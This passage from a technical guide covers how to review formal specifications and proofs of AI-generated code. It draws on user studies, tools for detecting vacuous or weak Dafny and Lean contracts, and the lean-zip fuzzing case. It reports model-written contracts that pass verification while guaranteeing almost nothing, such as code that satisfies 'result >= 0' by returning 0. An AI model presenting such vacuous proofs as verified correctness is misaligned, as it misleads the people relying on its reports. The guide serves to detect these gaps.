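*Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions* (Kaufman and Murali, 2026) tested 86 Python programmers, about two thirds of them professional developers. They saw small functions, each with a description and a one-line Python postcondition written by a language model, and judged whether the postcondition was correct. They recognized 74% of the correct postconditions but only 49% of the incorrect ones, about the same as a coin toss. Their average confidence was roughly 4 out of 5 whether they were right or wrong.

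The function with the largest gap returns the elements that two lists have in common, sorted and without repeats. For the lists [1, 1, 2] and [1, 4], it should return [1], but the incorrect postcondition required [1, 1]. Only 10% of the participants who saw this postcondition noticed the error, while 92% of those who saw the correct version accepted it.

Participants who caught an incorrect postcondition spent an average of 123 seconds on it, while those who accepted it spent 97. Neither programming experience nor practice in writing assertions predicted accuracy. Plain-language comments explaining the postcondition didn't help overall. When a comment left out part of the postcondition, participants were less accurate than with an exact comment and more confident than with no comment.

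Comments can still help someone who can't read the formal text. In *LeanSide* (2026), a study of a tool that checks students' proofs with Lean, 20 of 23 students found no additional information they needed in the Lean code. But one student learned from the code's comments that an accepted step was true only because both sides reduced to 0 = 0.

Kaufman and Murali's results for incorrect postconditions don't transfer directly to omissions, the errors that matter most here. In their experiment, an incorrect postcondition rejects some right answer. An attempted proof would often expose that error, because a correct program can't satisfy the postcondition. The experiment measured omissions less directly, by asking participants how completely each postcondition described the function. For correct postconditions, these ratings had a correlation of only 0.18 with an independent measure of how many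 bugs the postcondition could detect. Participants could also see a correct implementation, which someone reviewing only the statement doesn't have.

An older experiment found the same bias towards acceptance. In *STL*, Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023) gave 62 people rules in a formal language for describing behaviour over time and asked whether every plan that followed the rules would win a simple game of capture the flag. With three answers to choose from, participants were right 45% of the time on average. They did better on valid rules than on invalid ones, and showing the rules as English text or a decision tree made no significant difference. People familiar with formal methods scored somewhat higher but tended to be overconfident.

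A careful reader can do better, as one did in *AuXSpec* (2026) by finding 12 of 14 known errors in a set of Lean problems. But the evidence is limited. That reader was the only person in these studies to review a program's contract in Dafny, Verus, Lean or Rocq, and no study measured how often software engineers miss an omitted clause. *Modern Software Engineering with Verification Agents* (2026) describes an experiment, not yet run, on how well engineers understand Lean specifications, including one with a deliberately wrong clause.

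### An order for reading

LambdaClass' *The hitchhiker's guide to reading Lean 4 theorems* recommends reading the variables first, then the hypotheses, then the conclusion, and then putting the whole statement into plain English. This is a good start, but a weak statement can sound fine in English. The guide's example is a sorting function that is proved to return a list of the right length, but the list may not be sorted.

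Kaufman and Murali also asked ten developers to think aloud while judging postconditions. The developers often tested an example that should fail, but mostly to confirm a suspicion they already had. When they relied on intuition, they were wrong in 7 of 12 cases. Trying such examples every time therefore seems sensible, although nobody has tested whether the following procedure makes reviewers more accurate.

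1. Work from the request alone and write down the right answers for an ordinary input and several awkward ones. For `Largest`, these could be [3, 5], [5, 5], [−3, −5] and the empty list. Leave the comments in the file for later.
2. Open every definition that the statement uses, until only the language's own operations and familiar library functions remain.
3. Note each variable's type, including the variables in curly brackets in Lean. At every subtraction, division and list access, work out what happens below zero, at zero and past the end of the list.
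4. Add the missing parentheses wherever "and", "or" and arrows meet, following the language's rules and not the layout.
5. Find one concrete input that meets all the preconditions together. Then look for inputs that the program will receive but the preconditions exclude, and find out what handles them.
6. Check that each right answer from step 1 satisfies every promise.
7. Try wrong answers and name the clause that excludes each one. For [3, 5], the second clause of the `Largest` contract excludes 3 and the first excludes 8. Include the answers a lazy program would give, such as a constant, the first element, an empty list or the unchanged input.
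8. Put the statement into ordinary words and compare the result with the request and the comments. Take any difference to the person who made the request.

If a wrong answer in step 7 satisfies every clause, the statement is too weak. Adding a clause means repeating steps 5 to 7, because the new clause may contradict an old one or exclude a right answer.

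## Testing a statement with tools before relying on it

A reader finds a gap in a statement by thinking of a wrong answer that it allows. Tools can search for such answers systematically, or look for signs that the statement excludes nothing. The tests below are ordered roughly by how much reviewer and computer time they take.

### Is there a postcondition at all?

Dafny accepts a method with no postcondition (`ensures` clause) as long as it terminates and does nothing illegal, such as reading past the end of an array. Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues (2026), in *Verified but Vacuous*, measured how often this happens in their reproduction of the method from *Dafny as Verification-Aware Intermediate Language for Code Generation* (2025), in which a model writes a Dafny program and Dafny translates it to Python. With Claude Opus 4.7 as the model, Dafny accepted 99.1% of 1,640 samples for HumanEval,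 a set of short Python tasks. Only 5.3% of the accepted samples had any `ensures` clause, and only 1.9% had one that mentioned a separately defined specification. On two other sets of tasks, about a tenth of the accepted samples had an `ensures` clause, and fewer than 3% had one that mentioned such a specification.

The prompt probably explains most of this. Its worked example is a method with no postcondition, followed by a list of `expect` statements, which are tested only at run time. The model copied that form. Most of the code worked, since 92.6% of the samples passed HumanEval's basic tests, but it would be a mistake to report 99.1% as the share of programs that Dafny had proved correct.

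Vempaty and colleagues' check parses the program and accepts a method only if at least one `ensures` clause names a predicate or function from the specification file. It takes less than 10 milliseconds per component. They developed it after finding that about 27% of the verified components in an early version of their pipeline, VCG, did not meet this condition. In one typical case, a predicate described the right answer, but the contract never used it. The only postcondition was `result >= 0`, which the program satisfied by returning 0.

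The researchers warn that a contract can express the intended meaning without referring to a named predicate. The contract of `Largest` writes out both its clauses and names no predicate, so the check would reject it. The check would also accept `ensures Correct(s, m)` even if `Correct` were defined as `true`. It is therefore most useful in a pipeline where a model writes the contract and should be using an existing specification. It finds little when a person fixed the contract beforehand.

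Passing the check is also weak evidence that a specification is good. VCG now requires every component to pass it, yet 124 of 1,080 fully verified samples (11.5%) failed hidden tests on one set of Rust tasks, and 229 of 1,545 (14.8%) failed on another. These failures may come from weak specifications or from errors in the translation from Dafny to Rust, the code around the program or the tests, and the study doesn't separate these causes.

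### Did the proof need its goal?

Contradictory assumptions, such as the precondition of `LargestSorted` that no list can meet, can be detected from the proof. *Static Coverage in Deductive Software Verification* (Tomb and Joshi, 2025) describes how Dafny does this. Dafny labels each assumption, program step and goal before it passes the formula to the solver. When the solver reports "unsatisfiable", it can also return an unsatisfiable core, a subset of the labelled items that is enough for a contradiction.

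Take the version of `Largest` that returns `s[0]` after calling `Random(0)`, whose contract wrongly guarantees a natural number below 0. To prove that no element exceeds `m`, the solver receives roughly these facts:

$$r \ge 0, \qquad r < 0, \qquad m = s[0], \qquad \text{some element of } s \text{ exceeds } m.$$

The last one is the negated goal. The two facts about $r$ contradict each other, so the core doesn't include the negated goal. A proof that doesn't use its goal would also work for any other goal, even a false one, so Dafny warns that the proof relied on contradictory assumptions.

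Dafny's introduction to the feature explains that the option `--warn-contradictory-assumptions` turns on this warning. A second option, `--warn-redundant-assumptions`, reports assumptions that no proof needed, which can reveal a weak postcondition. In one of Tomb and Joshi's examples, a binary search requires a sorted array but has no postcondition. Dafny reports the precondition as unnecessary because it only has to prove that the search stays inside the array. A reader who knows that binary search depends on sorting will see that the contract lacks a postcondition whose proof would need the sorted array. Dafny's detailed log also lists program steps that no proof used, which here include the steps that return the result.

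Tomb and Joshi ran the analysis on four Dafny codebases. Total verification time rose by 20% to 73%, mainly because of a few difficult proofs, while the median time per proof changed by less than 6%. The analysis also made some fragile proofs fail. In the largest project, failures rose from 3 to 15 out of about 11,000 goals. Roughly three quarters of the 707 warnings were about unnecessary assumptions or assertions. The most serious discovery was a contradiction in Dafny's background axioms, which its developers have since fixed. Another 31 warnings came from deliberate proofs by contradiction, which a programmer can mark so that Dafny stops reporting them.

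The check can miss a contradiction because solvers don't always return the smallest core. If the core includes the goal, Dafny gives no warning even when the other facts contradict each other. A weak postcondition such as `result >= 0` also triggers no contradiction warning, because it doesn't contradict anything.

Tomb and Joshi note that other verifiers similar to Dafny could adopt the method. Meanwhile, a Verus user can put `assert(false)` at the start of a function in a scratch copy. If Verus proves it, the preconditions contradict each other. A failed proof is weaker evidence that they are consistent, because the solver may have missed a contradiction. In Lean or Rocq, it is better to prove that some input meets all the preconditions, such as the list [3, 5] for `listMax`.

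### Running the statement on right and wrong answers

The previous section recommended trying wrong answers by hand, but a computer can do the same with many more of them. In Lean, a few lines added to the challenge file make `Spec` executable:

```lean
instance (xs : List Int) (m : Int) : Decidable (Spec xs m) := by
  unfold Spec; infer_instance

#guard decide (Spec [3, 5] 5)
#guard !decide (Spec [3, 5] 3)
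#guard !decide (Spec [3, 5] 8)
```

The `instance` makes Lean look for a procedure for deciding whether `Spec` holds for particular values. Each `#guard` line causes an error unless its expression is true, and `!` means "not". The correct `Spec` passes all three tests. The version with missing parentheses fails the last two because it accepts every answer for a nonempty list. The reviewer can find that mistake without knowing how Lean groups "and" with arrows, and before the model has written any code.

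*VeriContest* (Xie, Pawagi and colleagues, 2026) tested postconditions on a large scale, for a benchmark of 1,006 programming problems in Verus. Its tool, Post2Exe, translates a postcondition into a Rust program that checks whether the postcondition accepts a given input and output. A good postcondition accepts every right output and rejects every wrong one. The right outputs came from the benchmark's verified programs, and the wrong ones came from programs that a model deliberately wrote with flaws, from small automatic changes to the code, and from direct changes to right outputs. The median problem had 2,610 wrong outputs.

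Post2Exe could translate 85% of the postconditions. It found 60 that accepted a wrong output, although human experts had already reviewed the specifications. One was for a function that returns the first and last positions of a number in a sorted array, or −1 for both if the number is absent. The postcondition didn't exclude other negative numbers, so it accepted answers such as [−9, −8]. People had to review the postconditions that Post2Exe couldn't translate, including those that make a claim about infinitely many values.

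*AuXSpec* handles such claims in Lean by adding a second version of the postcondition. Lean could evaluate the original directly, as it can with `Spec`, for 1,079 of 3,037 programming problems. For the others, a model wrote an executable version, and AI agents proved that both versions accept the same outputs for every valid input. The median proof was 112 lines long, but the proofs are necessary because the tests run only the executable version. Attempting the proofs exposed errors in 31 problems that had passed all their tests. In 19 of those, the error was in the original postcondition, which the tests had never run.

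The researchers also compared these proof attempts with expert review. One of them, who had experience with Lean, checked 300 of the problems against their descriptions without help from a model.

| How the error came to light | Specification errors |
|---|---|
| Expert review alone | 9 |
| Proof attempts alone | 2 |
| Both | 3 |

A proof attempt here means trying to prove that the two versions of the postcondition agree, not that a program is correct. In the nine cases that only the reviewer caught, both versions contained the same misunderstanding, so the proof that they agreed succeeded. The reviewer missed two errors. In one, a clause seemed to mean that for every `i` below `n`, A holds exactly when B does, but Lean grouped it differently and the postcondition rejected every output. The other involved floating-point numbers, which Lean's logic treats as opaque, so nobody could prove or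 disprove that the versions agreed.

The test cases and the language models that judged the specifications had missed all 14 errors. The tests were still useful, since they had caught other errors that the researchers had already repaired. Fourteen errors and one reviewer are too few to estimate how well testing or review works in general, but the small overlap in what they caught is a good reason to use both.

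Testing postconditions can miss mistakes in preconditions. Experts reviewed 100 specifications that had passed AuXSpec's automatic checks and found 10 wrong, all because of errors in their preconditions. The checks had included some valid and invalid inputs but still missed these errors, so a reviewer should choose test inputs as carefully as outputs, especially near the boundary between valid and invalid.

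Testing the finished program is not enough; its specification needs testing too, because a correct program can easily have a specification that would also allow a wrong one. On VeriContest's LeetCode problems, 1,316 of VCG's samples were fully verified and passed the hidden tests, but only 535 of them (41%) also passed the benchmark's checks on the specification. Some of the specifications that failed may be reasonable alternatives, because the checks require a precondition equivalent to the reference one.

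### Changing the program to see whether the proof still passes

Test cases check only the outputs that somebody thought to include. A verifier can instead work out whether the contract allows more than one answer for any valid input. Silva, Amaral and colleagues (2026), in *DafnyCert*, call a specification strong if it allows exactly one output for every valid input, and weak if some valid input has several. For `Largest`, a simplified version of their test for strength looks like this:

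```dafny
method SameAnswer(s: seq<int>)
  requires s != []
{
  var a := Largest(s);
  var b := Largest(s);
  assert a == b;
}
```

Dafny uses only the contract of `Largest` here, so it can prove the assertion only if the contract forces the two answers to be equal. With both clauses, it does. Without `m in s`, the answers for [3, 5] could be 5 and 8, so the proof fails. A proof can also fail when the specification is strong enough, because the solver may need a hint. For example, Dafny often needs one to conclude that two sequences with the same elements in the same order are equal.

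To show that a specification is weak, DafnyCert looks for a second program that meets the same contract and gives a different answer:

1. It makes many altered versions of the program, called mutants, using an existing tool named MutDafny and some extra kinds of change.
2. It asks Dafny to verify each mutant against the unchanged contract.
3. It runs the original and each surviving mutant on up to 200 inputs that meet the precondition.
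4. If their outputs differ, it saves the mutant and the input as a certificate that anyone can recheck with Dafny.

The third step is essential because a mutant that survives can behave the same as the original code. For example, if `Largest` replaced `m` when `s[k] >= m` instead of `s[k] > m`, the proof would still pass and every answer would be the same.

One weak specification was for a program that counts the rungs to add to a ladder so that no step is too long. Its postcondition required only a non-negative result. DafnyCert replaced the whole body with `result := 0`, and Dafny accepted it. On a ladder with one rung at height 463 and a maximum step of 1, the original returned 462 and the replacement returned 0.

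Silva and colleagues tested 3,910 verified Dafny methods from two benchmarks and obtained certificates showing that 587 specifications were strong and 3,323 were weak. DafnyCert found the certificate by itself for 87.7% of the strong specifications and 91.9% of the weak ones, and they completed the difficult cases by other means. The median time was 2.6 seconds for strong specifications and 35 seconds for weak ones.

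The certificates also exposed many wrong labels in the benchmarks. In one, a language model had written specifications that were supposed to be strong, but 252 of the 359 in files with a single method were weak. In the other, human annotators did much better, but 19 of the 185 specifications they had judged to be strong, about one in ten, were weak.

The simplest change, replacing the whole body with default values, exposed 69% of the weak specifications in a sample of 431, though it produced only 0.6% of the mutants. Anyone can try this by hand before running a larger search. It probably works because a body without loops needs no new invariants, whereas a small change to a loop can make the old proof fail even if the contract allows the new behaviour.

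Replacing the body with a constant doesn't expose every gap in a contract. If the contract of `Largest` lacked `m in s`, a constant body wouldn't reveal the omission, but starting the loop with `s[0] + 1` would. With that clause and its invariant missing, Dafny would accept the altered program, which returns 4 for the list [3].

A weak specification can be appropriate when a problem has more than one acceptable answer. A compressor can choose among many valid encodings, and a route finder may have several shortest routes. The certificate gives the reviewer a concrete pair of answers, and the reviewer decides whether both are acceptable. A strong specification can still be wrong, since a contract that mistakenly asks for the smallest element would also pass the strength test.

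Changing the statement can reveal similar gaps. IronSpec, an earlier tool for Dafny, makes a specification stricter and checks whether the program still meets it. If the program does, it guarantees something the original specification didn't require. For example, the correct version of `Largest` would still verify after `m in s` was added to a contract that lacked it, and the reviewer could then keep the new clause. Silva and colleagues report that IronSpec found ten specification bugs in six verified systems.

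These gaps occur in serious software too. Silva and colleagues describe an earlier study of IronFleet, a distributed system verified in Dafny. The program carried out each request only once, but its specification didn't require this. The researchers made a small change that disabled the protection against duplicates, and the system still passed verification.

### Translating the statement back into English

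A contract can be consistent and allow only one answer yet still describe the wrong task, so it also has to be compared with the original request. Having a language model compare them takes little effort, but the result isn't a proof, and a person has to decide how far to trust it.

Amster, Baker and colleagues (2026) found in *claimcheck* that it helps to split the comparison between two models. The first receives the formal statement without the request and explains it in English. The second compares that explanation with the request and reports any difference. The first model doesn't receive the request because a model that has just read "remove the first element" is biased toward finding exactly that in the contract. One Dafny contract in their tests required the output to equal `a[0..a.Length - 1]`. The first model correctly explained that this leaves out the last element, and the second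 detected the mismatch.

The test used 3,234 pairs of requests and formal statements in Dafny, Lean, Rocq and Isabelle, another proof assistant. Some pairs contained a deliberate fault. About a third contained a harmless rewrite of a correct statement, so that a model couldn't score well merely by detecting edits. Each score in the table is the average of the percentage of correct statements that the method accepted and the percentage of faulty ones that it rejected, so guessing would score 50.

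| Method | Dafny | Lean | Rocq | Isabelle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One model sees both texts | 84.0 | 79.7 | 79.6 | 81.5 |
| The same, with a list of harmless rewrites and common faults | 88.9 | 83.2 | 83.0 | 85.3 |
| Claimcheck | 93.1 | 87.9 | 88.0 | 91.3 |

Most of claimcheck's advantage comes from fewer false alarms. On Lean, it caught fewer faults than the single model with the list, 88.4% compared with 95.9%. A reviewer who would rather investigate a false alarm than miss a fault might therefore prefer the simpler method for Lean. On Dafny, claimcheck caught more faults (94.5%) and raised fewer false alarms.

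The benefit of splitting the task also shrinks as models improve. Gemini 3.7 Flash scored between 92.2 and 95.6 in a single call with the list. Adding the English explanation changed its scores by less than one point, although the second model in that experiment could also see the formal statement. But in the main experiment, claimcheck's success at catching faults fell by 6.0 to 8.8 points when the researchers showed the request to the first model.

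These scores may overstate how well the method works on real contracts. All the statements are short, and the faults in the Lean, Rocq and Isabelle sets come from applying fixed editing rules to mathematics problems. In the Rocq and Isabelle sets, most of the faulty statements assert the opposite of the correct one, which is easy to notice. The Dafny set is closer to the reviewer's task because it contains program contracts and every faulty one still verifies, but it has only 362 pairs.

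A bigger concern is that the judging model may misread the request in the same way as the model that wrote the statement. Suppose someone asks for the second-largest element and wants 3 for the list [5, 5, 3], but the model writes a contract that gives 5. Even with a perfect description of the contract, the judging model will approve it if it also takes "second-largest" to allow repeated values. Amster and colleagues didn't measure how often this happens. The nearest evidence is from AuXSpec, where nine specifications passed the models' judgment before a person noticed that they misrepresented the task.

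A judge model from a different company may reduce the risk, but models with similar training can still share a misreading. The person who made the request is a better judge of what it meant. They can read the English explanation and a few worked answers, such as "for [5, 5, 3], the result is 5". The worked answers matter because an explanation can leave out part of a contract, as some of the comments in Kaufman and Murali's experiment did. The answers should come from running the statement, so that a mistake in the explanation can't affect them.

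## Compiler, runtime and unproved code: the case of lean-zip

A Lean theorem about a program describes a mathematical function. People run machine code that a compiler made from that function, along with a runtime, libraries and an operating system. Even a well-tested theorem statement covers almost none of this. lean-zip, the compression library whose round-trip law came up earlier, is a good case to study because a researcher attacked the compiled program within two months of the first proofs.

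### The theorem, clause by clause

zlib is a C library that a great many programs use to compress data. In February 2026, Kim Morrison of the Lean Focused Research Organization, which develops Lean, had Claude agents rewrite it in Lean. De Moura (2026), in *When AI Writes the World’s Software, Who Verifies It?*, describes four steps. The agents wrote a readable Lean version, ran zlib's existing tests on it, stated and proved theorems about it, and then started on a faster version to be proved equivalent to the first.

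Most of the effort went into the proofs. *Why Lean?* (2026), a set of notes based partly on Claude's reading of the project, reports that the decompressor took 4 sessions to write and 25 to prove correct. De Moura stresses how little human guidance the agents had, but *Why Lean?* credits the human expert with deciding what to prove and working out why the hardest proofs failed.

This is the main theorem, with shorter names and the size limit written as a power of two:

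```lean
theorem zlib_roundtrip (d : ByteArray) (level : UInt8) (h : d.size < 2 ^ 30) :
    decompress (compress d level) = .ok d
```

`d` is any sequence of bytes, including an empty one. `level` sets how hard the compressor tries, and its type allows every number from 0 to 255, although the library documents only 0 to 9. `h` is the precondition that the data is smaller than 1,073,741,824 bytes, or one gigabyte. The last line is the promise. The decompressor can return either an error or `.ok` with some data, so the theorem rules out both a failure and an altered result. Writing $C$ for the compressor and $D$ for the decompressor, it is

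$$|d| < 2^{30} \;\Rightarrow\; D(C(d, \ell)) = \text{ok}(d) \quad\text{for all data } d \text{ and levels } \ell.$$

The theorem does not cover larger data, damaged files, or files compressed by other programs. De Moura's talk *Lean* (2026) therefore overstates the result when it presents the code as proved "for every possible input".

There are two explanations of the size limit. De Moura's is that it is a by-product of how Claude built the proof. Lean has to check that every function finishes, and a common way to ensure this is to give the function a counter, called fuel, that drops by one at each step. When the fuel runs out, the function stops, even if its work is incomplete. The proof then has to show that the fuel is sufficient, which is easier if the size of the data is limited. De Moura thinks a human engineer would probably have removed the limit.

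*Why Lean?* instead calls the limit a guard against zip bombs, small files that expand to an enormous size. Both explanations may be right, for different versions of the code. One gigabyte was never a limit of the format, so a reviewer who saw that number in the statement would have been right to ask about it. *Why Lean?* also prints a later theorem about the compression format inside zlib, in which the caller chooses the maximum output size. The theorem's comment describes this maximum as large enough to hold the input, but the precondition uses `<`, so data of exactly the maximum size isn't covered.

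### What ties the code to the DEFLATE format

The theorem alone also allows the do-nothing pair of functions mentioned earlier, but a more realistic danger is a mistake shared by the compressor and decompressor. Data in the zlib format ends with a checksum, a number computed from the data that lets a program detect damage. If Claude had made a mistake in the checksum code and used that code in both functions, every file would still be unchanged after compression and decompression, but other zlib programs would reject the compressed files.

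The compressed data inside a zlib file is in the DEFLATE format. Nayuki's *Unspecified edge cases in the DEFLATE standard* explains that the standard mainly specifies decompression, and that any stream that decompresses correctly is compliant. So if $D$ decodes exactly as the standard requires, the round-trip theorem $D(C(d, \ell)) = \text{ok}(d)$ implies that the compressor's output is a valid encoding of $d$. The reviewer can therefore concentrate on whether the decompressor follows the standard.

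Part of that evidence is in the proofs. *Lean 4 Roundtrip Proof Patterns*, a set of instructions for AI agents whose theorem names match lean-zip's, describes a second decoder, written for clarity, that treats the file as a list of bits. For each block, it reads one bit that marks whether the block is the last and two bits that give its type, then decodes the block by that type. A reader can compare this with the standard step by step. The proof shows that the compressor's output is a list of bits that this decoder turns back into the data, with fewer than eight bits of padding added at the end of the list. Other lemmas connect this decoder to the one that runs. According to *Why Lean?*, one file proves that the fast code's position in the byte array always matches the position in the list of bits.

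Other theorems in the project are about internal consistency. One is that no code word is the beginning of another, so the decoder can always determine where a code word ends. Another is that the checksum of two joined pieces of data can be computed from the checksum of the first piece and the bytes of the second. These theorems are useful in larger proofs, but they do little to show that the code follows the standard. For example, a checksum function that always returned 0 would also satisfy the second theorem.

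The rest of the evidence is zlib's test suite. De Moura writes that passing it confirmed that the two libraries behave equivalently. Tests can't establish that, but tests with files or checksums from other programs would expose a mistake shared by both functions.

*An Implementation of Deflate in Coq* (Senjak, 2018) takes a more direct approach. It formalizes the standard as a specification, tests that specification, and then proves that the compressor is the inverse of the decompressor. The reviewer therefore has one document to compare with the standard before reading any theorem about the code.

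A smaller project shows why tests and theorems work well together. ImperialViolet's *We have proof automation now* (2026) describes a decompressor in Lean for Zstandard, a newer format. Part of it builds a table of states. Each state has a symbol to output, a number of bits to read, and a base number that the decoder adds to those bits to find the next state. Language models proved four properties of this table in about 20 minutes:

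- it has the right size
- each symbol has the right number of states
- every next state exists
- for each symbol in use and each possible next state, exactly one of the symbol's states leads there

All four would still hold if somebody shuffled the rows of the table, because none of them specifies which state belongs to which symbol. A decoder with a shuffled table would produce nonsense. The Zstandard standard includes three sample tables, which ImperialViolet used as ordinary tests. These would almost certainly catch a shuffle that the theorem allows, though the theorem also covers the many tables that nobody tested.

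### Attacking the compiled program

In April 2026, Gopinathan tested lean-zip by fuzzing, which means running a program on huge numbers of altered inputs to try to make it fail (*Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*). Gopinathan first removed all the theorems and documentation so that the Claude agent running the tests wouldn't learn that the code was verified and give up early. Gopinathan also removed the library's links to the original C version of zlib, which lean-zip offered as an alternative to its own Lean code.

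Claude ran 16 fuzzers in parallel for about 19 hours on six parts of the library, including raw DEFLATE decompression, compression and the code that unpacks ZIP archives. It also wrote 48 files by hand, modelled on known zlib vulnerabilities, and built versions of the program that immediately report illegal memory access or undefined behaviour. After 105,823,818 runs, it had found no memory errors in the code compiled from lean-zip's own Lean source, but it had found two other bugs.

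The first bug was in the ZIP archive parser. A ZIP file lists the compressed size of each file it contains. lean-zip tried to allocate that much memory without comparing the listed size with the size of the archive, so a 156-byte archive with a listed size of several exabytes crashed the program. The usual `unzip` program checks the listed size first. The parser had no theorems, so the bug didn't violate any theorem statement.

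The second bug was in Lean's runtime, the C++ code that manages memory and files for every compiled Lean program. To make room for an array of $n$ bytes, the runtime allocated $24 + n$ bytes, using 64-bit arithmetic that wraps around to zero when a number gets too large. With the largest possible $n$, the result was

$$24 + (2^{64} - 1) \equiv 23 \pmod{2^{64}}.$$

The program then had a buffer of about 23 bytes but could read a practically unlimited amount of data into it. This is a heap buffer overflow, a kind of bug that attackers can sometimes use to take control of a program. The bug affected every version of Lean 4 up to then. Another 156-byte archive could trigger it through the same unchecked size field, so checking that field in the parser would also have blocked this route to the runtime bug.

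The absence of memory errors elsewhere is impressive compared with the original zlib, which people have examined for decades. zlib's *A Massively Spiffy Yet Delicately Unobtrusive Compression Library* lists recent repairs to the C code, including fixes for a function that could write up to 8 megabytes past the end of a 32-kilobyte buffer and for a bug that Claude Opus 5.5 found. But lean-zip's round-trip theorem only partly explains the difference, because Lean checks array accesses, or requires a proof that they are safe, even in programs with no correctness theorem. Measuring how much the proofs added would require a similar attack on an unproved Lean library. The fuzzers were also looking mainly for crashes, so their failure to find wrong output is only weak evidence that the decompressor returns the right data for files from other programs.

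Gopinathan's title led to an argument about what the experiment had shown. When a post described the findings as real problems in formally verified code, Weissenbacher (2026) replied that the problems were in the parser and the runtime, which nobody had verified. This is correct, and Gopinathan makes the same point in the article. Neither bug contradicts a proof. But the bugs still matter to someone whose server crashes, and "verified library" is misleading if it leads people to think that the proofs cover the archive code.

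Lean's developers quickly fixed the overflow and added checks to all the relevant places where the runtime computes an allocation size, according to the release notes for Lean version 4.29.1 (2026), dated April 14. A request for an impossible amount of memory now ends in an out-of-memory error. This removes the dangerous bug, but preventing the crash requires a repair to the parser. *Why Lean?* reports that the project's set of malformed test archives grew from 12 to 47 by late April and that the agents closed dozens of other gaps in the archive code.

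### What else the proof takes for granted

The trusted base is everything that must be right for a proof to apply to the running program. It includes the runtime, the compiler, and the separate code that Lean runs for many basic operations in place of their logical definitions. Nobody has proved that this code always agrees with the definitions.

In September 2026, Trail of Bits reported a string function whose compiled code disagreed with its logical definition. The function should return part of a string. For a position far beyond the end, the logical definition gives an empty string, but the compiled code returned the whole string. Trail of Bits used this disagreement to build a false proof, which can be detected from its list of axioms because it needs native evaluation. The danger for verified programs is harder to see. Suppose a function is proved never to reveal text beyond a given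 position, and the proof relies on the result being empty there. The proof is valid, uses only standard axioms and passes every kernel, yet the compiled program can reveal the whole string.

The mismatch was in every stable version of Lean up to 4.33.1. The developers merged a fix for the memory-safety part about three hours after the report, and a fix for the rest five days later. The Zulip Chat Archive records an earlier, similar fault in an array function in December 2025, with a fix proposed less than half an hour after a user reported it.

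The proof also doesn't cover foreign code. The project's README, *lean-zip*, describes the library as Lean bindings for the C versions of zlib and Zstandard, and its example calls `Zlib.compress`. The theorem is about a different, similarly named function, `ZlibEncode.compress`. Before relying on the theorem, a user must check which implementation their program calls. Any contract the project assumes for foreign code needs the same scrutiny as the assumed specifications discussed earlier.

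The operating system can also break an unstated assumption. The README warns that when lean-zip unpacks an archive, another user of the same computer could replace a newly created directory with a link to somewhere else before lean-zip writes files into it. The files would then end up wherever the link points. A proof that each file goes to the right place would probably assume that the directory has not been replaced.

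The theorem statement also omits properties such as speed, so the round-trip theorem would hold however slow the decompressor was. ImperialViolet's Zstandard decoder is about ten times slower than the standard tool, and according to the article, a small edit can make a Lean program much slower still. Lean changes an array in place only while nothing else in the program refers to it. If an edit leaves a second reference, Lean has to copy the array before changing it. Both versions compute the same function, so every theorem about one is true of the other.

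Memory use is similar, because a function in Lean's logic never runs out of memory. Timing leaks, in which an attacker learns a secret from how long a program takes, are similar too. For example, a program might compare a password with the correct one letter by letter and stop at the first difference. A slower program that always compares every letter returns the same answers, so the two are equal in Lean's logic. De Moura gives the example of an AI-written encryption library whose running time depends on the key. A proof can rule out such a leak only if the statement uses a model of the program that includes timing.

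Some projects shrink the trusted base by proving theorems about machine instructions, as Kaashoek and Zeldovich did for the xv6 kernel. *Why Lean?* describes evm-asm, in which AI agents write assembly code for the operations of the Ethereum blockchain and prove each one correct. Running the program then doesn't depend on a correct compiler. But 27 of the project's files use native evaluation, which its rules forbid, so some of its proofs still depend on Lean's compiler. ImperialViolet describes a more modest attempt to prove short pieces of assembly equivalent to Lean functions. It worked for tiny functions, but neither the author nor several language models could get it to work for larger ones.

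### Where earlier studies found the bugs

People found bugs in the software around verified code long before AI wrote any verified code. CompCert is a C compiler whose developers proved, in Coq, that its main stages preserve the meaning of the program being compiled. In 2011, Yang and colleagues tested it and other compilers with Csmith, a tool that generates random C programs and checks whether they give the same results when built with different compilers. As Gopinathan notes, they found no bugs in CompCert's verified optimisation stages but found some in its front end, which was unverified at the time. The other compilers had bugs in their optimisation stages, so this is good evidence that the proofs helped.

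In *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017) looked at IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, three systems in which several computers cooperate over a network. They found 16 bugs by reading and testing the code.

| Where the bug was | Number |
|---|---|
| unverified code connecting the proved part to the network, the disk and other software | 11 |
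| specification | 3 |
| verification tools | 2 |
| verified protocol code | 0 |

The connecting code was a small part of what the proofs depended on, but it contained most of the bugs. Such code relies on assumptions about the outside world, such as whether a message can be cut short or a write to disk can fail halfway, and those assumptions can be wrong. Both of Gopinathan's bugs arose in a similar way, because the program accepted a number from a file without checking it.

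These counts can help reviewers decide where to look, but they don't measure how common each kind of bug is. Specification errors are probably underrepresented, because a program that correctly implements a wrong specification doesn't crash.

### What to test and review by ordinary means

A reviewer who has skipped the code and the proof should spend some of the saved time on the following.

1. **Unproved code.** Follow the program from its outermost function and note which functions no theorem covers. Read those like any other code, starting with whatever reads files, network messages or user input. For lean-zip, this would have led straight to the archive parser.
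2. **The finished program.** Fuzz the version that users will run, from its real inputs, with tools that detect memory errors. Include sizes and positions near the largest number the machine can represent, since both the runtime bug and the string bug needed one. Gopinathan's agent did most of this overnight.
3. **The proved property.** Test it on the compiled program too. Compressing and decompressing a few thousand files adds nothing to the theorem, but it does test the compiler and the runtime.
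4. **Other implementations.** Compress files with lean-zip and open them with `gunzip`, then do the reverse. This is the cheapest way to find a mistake that the compressor and decompressor share.
5. **Time and memory.** Measure both on large and hostile inputs, and have the operating system enforce limits. lean-zip can limit the output when it decompresses a whole file at once, but according to its README, it has no such limit when it decompresses a stream, so the calling program has to count the bytes itself.
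6. **Secrets.** If the program handles keys or passwords, have a specialist check the compiled code for timing leaks, because a compiler can introduce a leak that the source code doesn't have.
7. **Updates.** Rebuild the program when the compiler or runtime gets a security fix, even though the theorem hasn't changed. New versions of Lean can break old proofs, which tempts projects to put off updating. To make this easier, Lean also released the April overflow fix for the older 4.28 series on the same day.

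## How often models deliver proved code

This kind of review starts when a model returns code with a proof that the checker accepts. By late 2026, the best agents do this for almost every short program if someone else writes the theorem statement. They are less reliable on whole libraries, and they often get the statement wrong when they write it themselves. Published success rates range from 0% to 100%, mainly because the tests involve different tasks.

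### What goes into a success rate

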